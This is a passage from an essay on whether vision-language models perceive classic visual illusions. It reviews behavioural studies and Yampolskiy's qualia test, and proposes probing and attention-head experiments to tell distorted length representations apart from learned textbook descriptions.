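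Changing the picture can make a model's answers more accurate without settling this. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 90.48 per cent accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6, partly by removing or weakening whatever caused the illusion. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they left the picture unchanged but told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. A model could follow that instruction fairly well without seeing small differences.

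### How it is and how it looks

The question "Which line is longer?" is ambiguous when the picture is an illusion, because it could be about the lines' actual lengths or how long they look. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models about each separately. They used both genuine illusions and fake ones, such as a picture in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger. They also tested their pictures on 52 people, and dropped their version of the Ponzo illusion because it fooled too few of them.

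GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, a higher rate than the human participants achieved. But it did so for only three of the fake versions of those 21 pictures. For 17 of the fakes, it correctly answered that one thing appeared different from the other but wrongly added that they were really the same. Claude 3.5 made this mistake on 16 of the 17 fakes the researchers gave it. The human participants made no mistakes on the fakes.

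So both models had apparently learned that things in pictures like these look different but are the same. But recognising a famous figure can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 made the same mistake almost as often when the researchers removed the surrounding circles and other causes of illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues also acknowledge having no independent evidence that the models reliably understand the difference between "appears" and "is".

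Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested this difference on much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, using new drawings of 25 illusions that varied in colour, size and position. In a reversed version of the Müller-Lyer figure, the fins swap places so that the other line looks longer, and a control version has no fins. For 11 of the illusions, some controls contained a real difference of 10 per cent, to test whether the models could detect differences of that size.

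He asked about each picture at eight levels of instruction, which he calls rungs. The first prompt falsely stated that the line that the illusion makes look shorter was slightly longer, then asked which line looked longer. The second asked neutrally how the picture looks, and the third added a warning not to be fooled. The fourth asked which line is *actually* longer. The last four asked about looks again, but only after revealing that the picture was an illusion on the fifth rung, what kind on the sixth, its name on the seventh, and the true answer on the eighth. With three wordings of each prompt and 16 repetitions, the two models gave 460,800 one-word answers. Half came from runs that allowed the model to "think", meaning to generate intermediate reasoning before answering.

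| Model and setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about looks, after being told the truth | Direction measure after being told the truth | Illusions with a stimulus-driven effect after being told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
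| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The share of illusion answers can be misleading. The prompt "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" pushes a model towards choosing a line, and a model might be biased towards the word "top". Watanabe's direction measure therefore uses only answers that name a side, and gives the proportion that match the illusion. A model that always answers "top" matches the illusion in one version of a figure but not in the reversed version, so it scores 0.5. A model that named the line with splayed fins 68 times, the other line 12 times and "same" 20 times would score 68/80, or 0.85, which is Sonnet's average with thinking on.

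Other illusions call for yes-or-no questions, such as whether straight lines look curved. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the illusions. He counts an effect as stimulus-driven if chance is unlikely to explain either the difference or, for figures with two sides, a direction measure above 0.5. Sonnet with thinking on met this standard for 16 of the 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Hering figures.

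For five figures, though, the models also gave the illusion answer for the controls. These were the Fraser spiral, the Kanizsa triangle, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, the Ouchi pattern and, for Haiku, the rotating snakes. The models reported a spiral where there was none and motion in patterns that people see as still. They were probably recognising the overall figure and giving its usual answer. In a check before the main experiment, the models named the illusion and its "typical" answer in their summarised thinking before replying.

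Sonnet was more selective with the rotating snakes. It also reported rotation in the controls, but with thinking enabled, it nearly always named the direction people see the real illusion turn. Evidently, recognizing the figure and being sensitive to its details can both affect the same answer.

The responses to false statements are further evidence of this sensitivity. On the controls, Sonnet usually accepted the prompt's false claim about which side was larger. On the illusions, both models mostly contradicted the prompt and named the side that the illusion makes look larger.

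### Three explanations

A vision-language model might answer that one Müller-Lyer line looks longer for any of three reasons. Its visual features might code that line as longer. This distorted representation would be a misperception in the sense that applies to a classifier with a miscoded feature. The features might instead code the lines as equal, and the model might have learned that people describe the line with splayed fins as looking longer. Or the model might have an inner appearance of a longer line and report it.

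If a simple distortion gave the model the wrong line lengths, the model would make the same error whether it was asked how long the lines are or how long they look. Sonnet's answers count against this, because it gave the illusion answer in less than 1 per cent of cases when Watanabe asked for the physical fact, but in most cases when he asked about looks.

The evidence is weaker than it seems, however, because the lines in Watanabe's illusion figures were always equal, and lines of different lengths appeared only in controls without fins. Sonnet might have coded one line as longer, recognised the figure, and answered "same" because that is the textbook answer. People who know the figure similarly report that the lines are equal but look unequal.

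A better test would use a figure in which the line that the fins make look longer is actually the shorter one. Suppose the line with splayed fins is 96 mm long and the other is 100 mm. If the fins make a model code the first line as 8 per cent too long, its coded length will be about 104 mm.

| Test | Distorted length only | Distorted length, with the textbook fact | Accurate length, with a learned description |
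|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines: which is longer? | The line with splayed fins | Same | Same |
| Equal lines: which looks longer? | The line with splayed fins | The line with splayed fins | The line with splayed fins |
| 96 mm with splayed fins against 100 mm: which is longer? | The 96 mm line | Same | The 100 mm line, unless the model recalls the textbook answer |
| A new kind of illusion that nobody has described, with equal lines: which is longer? | The line that the illusion favours | The line that the illusion favours | Same |

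Watanabe's results fit both of the last two columns. GPT-5's answers to Sun and colleagues' inverted figures suggest that it often recalled the textbook answer, but it could do so whether or not its coded lengths were accurate.

The direction measure doesn't separate the two explanations either. It rules out a preference for one side, but a model that has learned that the line with splayed fins looks longer can still follow the fins when they swap places, just by finding the splayed ones. A model that has learned a description that mentions position would do worse. In the Ponzo illusion, converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Sonnet's direction measure for this illusion was about 0.5, which could happen if it had learned that the *upper* bar looks longer and said so even when the converging lines pointed the other way.

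Sonnet's answers after it was told that the lines are equal do not show that its vision is partly closed off from belief, as people's is. The usual description of the figure already says that the lines are equal although one looks longer, so being told the truth gives a model no reason to change its answer about how they look. Watanabe acknowledges that the results resemble the persistence of human illusions but may equally reflect what models have learned about how people describe the figures, and he says that his data "cannot tell these apart".

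We can't predict a model's answers from an inner appearance without assuming something about how the appearance affects the words the model produces. If we assume it makes the model answer "longer" to questions about how things look, the prediction is the same as in every column of the table. We could also assume that the appearance misleads the model about the physical fact, but a distorted length would do that too.

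### What "it looks longer" is evidence of

Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* that answers about illusions can show that a system has experiences. His test presents a system with an illusion it hasn't met before and asks a multiple-choice question about what it sees. If the system repeatedly answers as people do, and guessing can't explain its success, he concludes that it experienced the illusion. He also cites earlier networks that reproduced the Müller-Lyer illusion and infers that even simple artificial systems are "rudimentary conscious".

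Yampolskiy was right to require novelty, but new drawings of famous illusions aren't novel enough. Watanabe's pictures were new but showed well-known illusions, so a model could still apply a description it had learned. A stricter test would use a kind of illusion that nobody had written about.

Even then, a humanlike answer would not show that the model has experiences, because the model could give that answer simply by encoding the length wrongly. Yampolskiy's argument works only if a system must experience an illusion to be subject to it, which is the point in dispute.

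Yampolskiy considers the objection that a system might predict what a person would experience without experiencing it. He replies that if the system predicts this by running a model of a human mind, and that model generates experiences, the whole system has them. But a system can predict people's answers without simulating anyone. For the Müller-Lyer figure, it only needs the rule that the line with splayed fins looks longer. Similarly, an optician can predict which colours a colour-blind customer will confuse without being colour-blind herself.

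The word "looks" in a model's output adds little to this evidence. The answer "it looks longer" is evidence that a model has visual appearances only if the model would be more likely to give that answer with them than without them. If it would give the answer 87 per cent of the time either way, someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had visual appearances should still think so after reading it. Such a difference is hard to establish for a model trained on human descriptions, because the training can lead it to produce the words in either case. A report from a model that had not learned how people talk about looks would be more informative.

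For the same reason, the output isn't evidence that the lines don't look unequal to the model. Someone who learned from a book that the lines look unequal may also see them that way. The answer "same" doesn't show this either, because people who have measured the lines also give it. Ullman mentions the worry that models only report text and have no subjective sense of a gap between appearance and reality, but he declines to take a side. His experiments don't require him to, because a model that reports an illusion in an ordinary picture of a duck is mistaken whatever its experience is like.

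### Measuring the lengths inside a model

A model's answers alone can hardly show whether it represents a length inaccurately or is repeating a description it learned, but measurements of its activations might. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to study whether the information a model needs for a correct answer is missing from its activations or present but unused. Its questions concern the colour, material and shape of ordinary objects. When a model calls a red traffic light green, for example, its activations may still contain evidence that the light is red.

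They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4 per cent of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70 per cent of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both small open models. Since a probe can miss evidence or give the right answer from irrelevant cues, they also calculated cautious lower bounds of 77.5 and 61 per cent by checking how the probe's results changed when they made the relevant part of the picture easier or harder to see. When they increased the models' attention to the object in question, the proportion of errors corrected was twice as high where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't.

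These two models are convenient for studying illusions because their encoding of the picture can't depend on the question. They process the picture first, and information passes only forwards. If such a model answers "same" to "Which is longer?" and "top" to "Which looks longer?", the difference must arise after it has encoded the picture.

A researcher could therefore train a probe to estimate the lengths of plain lines and then apply it to the encoded Müller-Lyer figure. Estimates of 108 mm and 100 mm for two 100 mm lines would suggest a distorted representation, while two estimates of 100 mm would favour a learned description. But the probe might have learned to respond to the width of the whole figure, including the fins, so the researcher would have to test it on lines with other attachments. The researcher could then change the encoded lengths, as with the Othello network, to see whether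 the model uses them.

Where the model's answer about looks comes from is a separate question. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, developed a method that could help to answer it. They showed five open models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. Because the picture stayed the same, they could copy activations from the model's run on one question into its run on the other to find which parts of the model made the answers differ.

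They found that answers from stored knowledge depended on a small group of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the total. An attention head is a component that moves information from one part of the input to another. When they switched these heads off, 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture. At most 7.5 per cent of the answers about the colour in the picture changed.

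The same experiment with "is longer" and "looks longer" could distinguish between the explanations consistent with Watanabe's data. If a model encodes the lines as equal and has learned how people describe them, switching off the heads that supply this description should make it answer that the lines look equal. If it encodes one line as longer and has learned the textbook fact that they are equal, switching off the heads that supply this fact should make it give the wrong answer about their physical lengths.

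Stored knowledge about illusions may not reach the answer in this way. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiment, the models tended to report the colour in the picture even when asked about the usual colour, whereas GPT-5 tended to give the textbook answer about illusions even when the picture contradicted it. Changing a model's activations also has limits. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) steers models towards particular visual concepts, which assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. According to its limitations section, conclusions about internal processes drawn from changes in behaviour also need checking by other methods. For an illusion, that would mean comparing the effect of changing the coded length with what an independent probe finds in the unaltered model.
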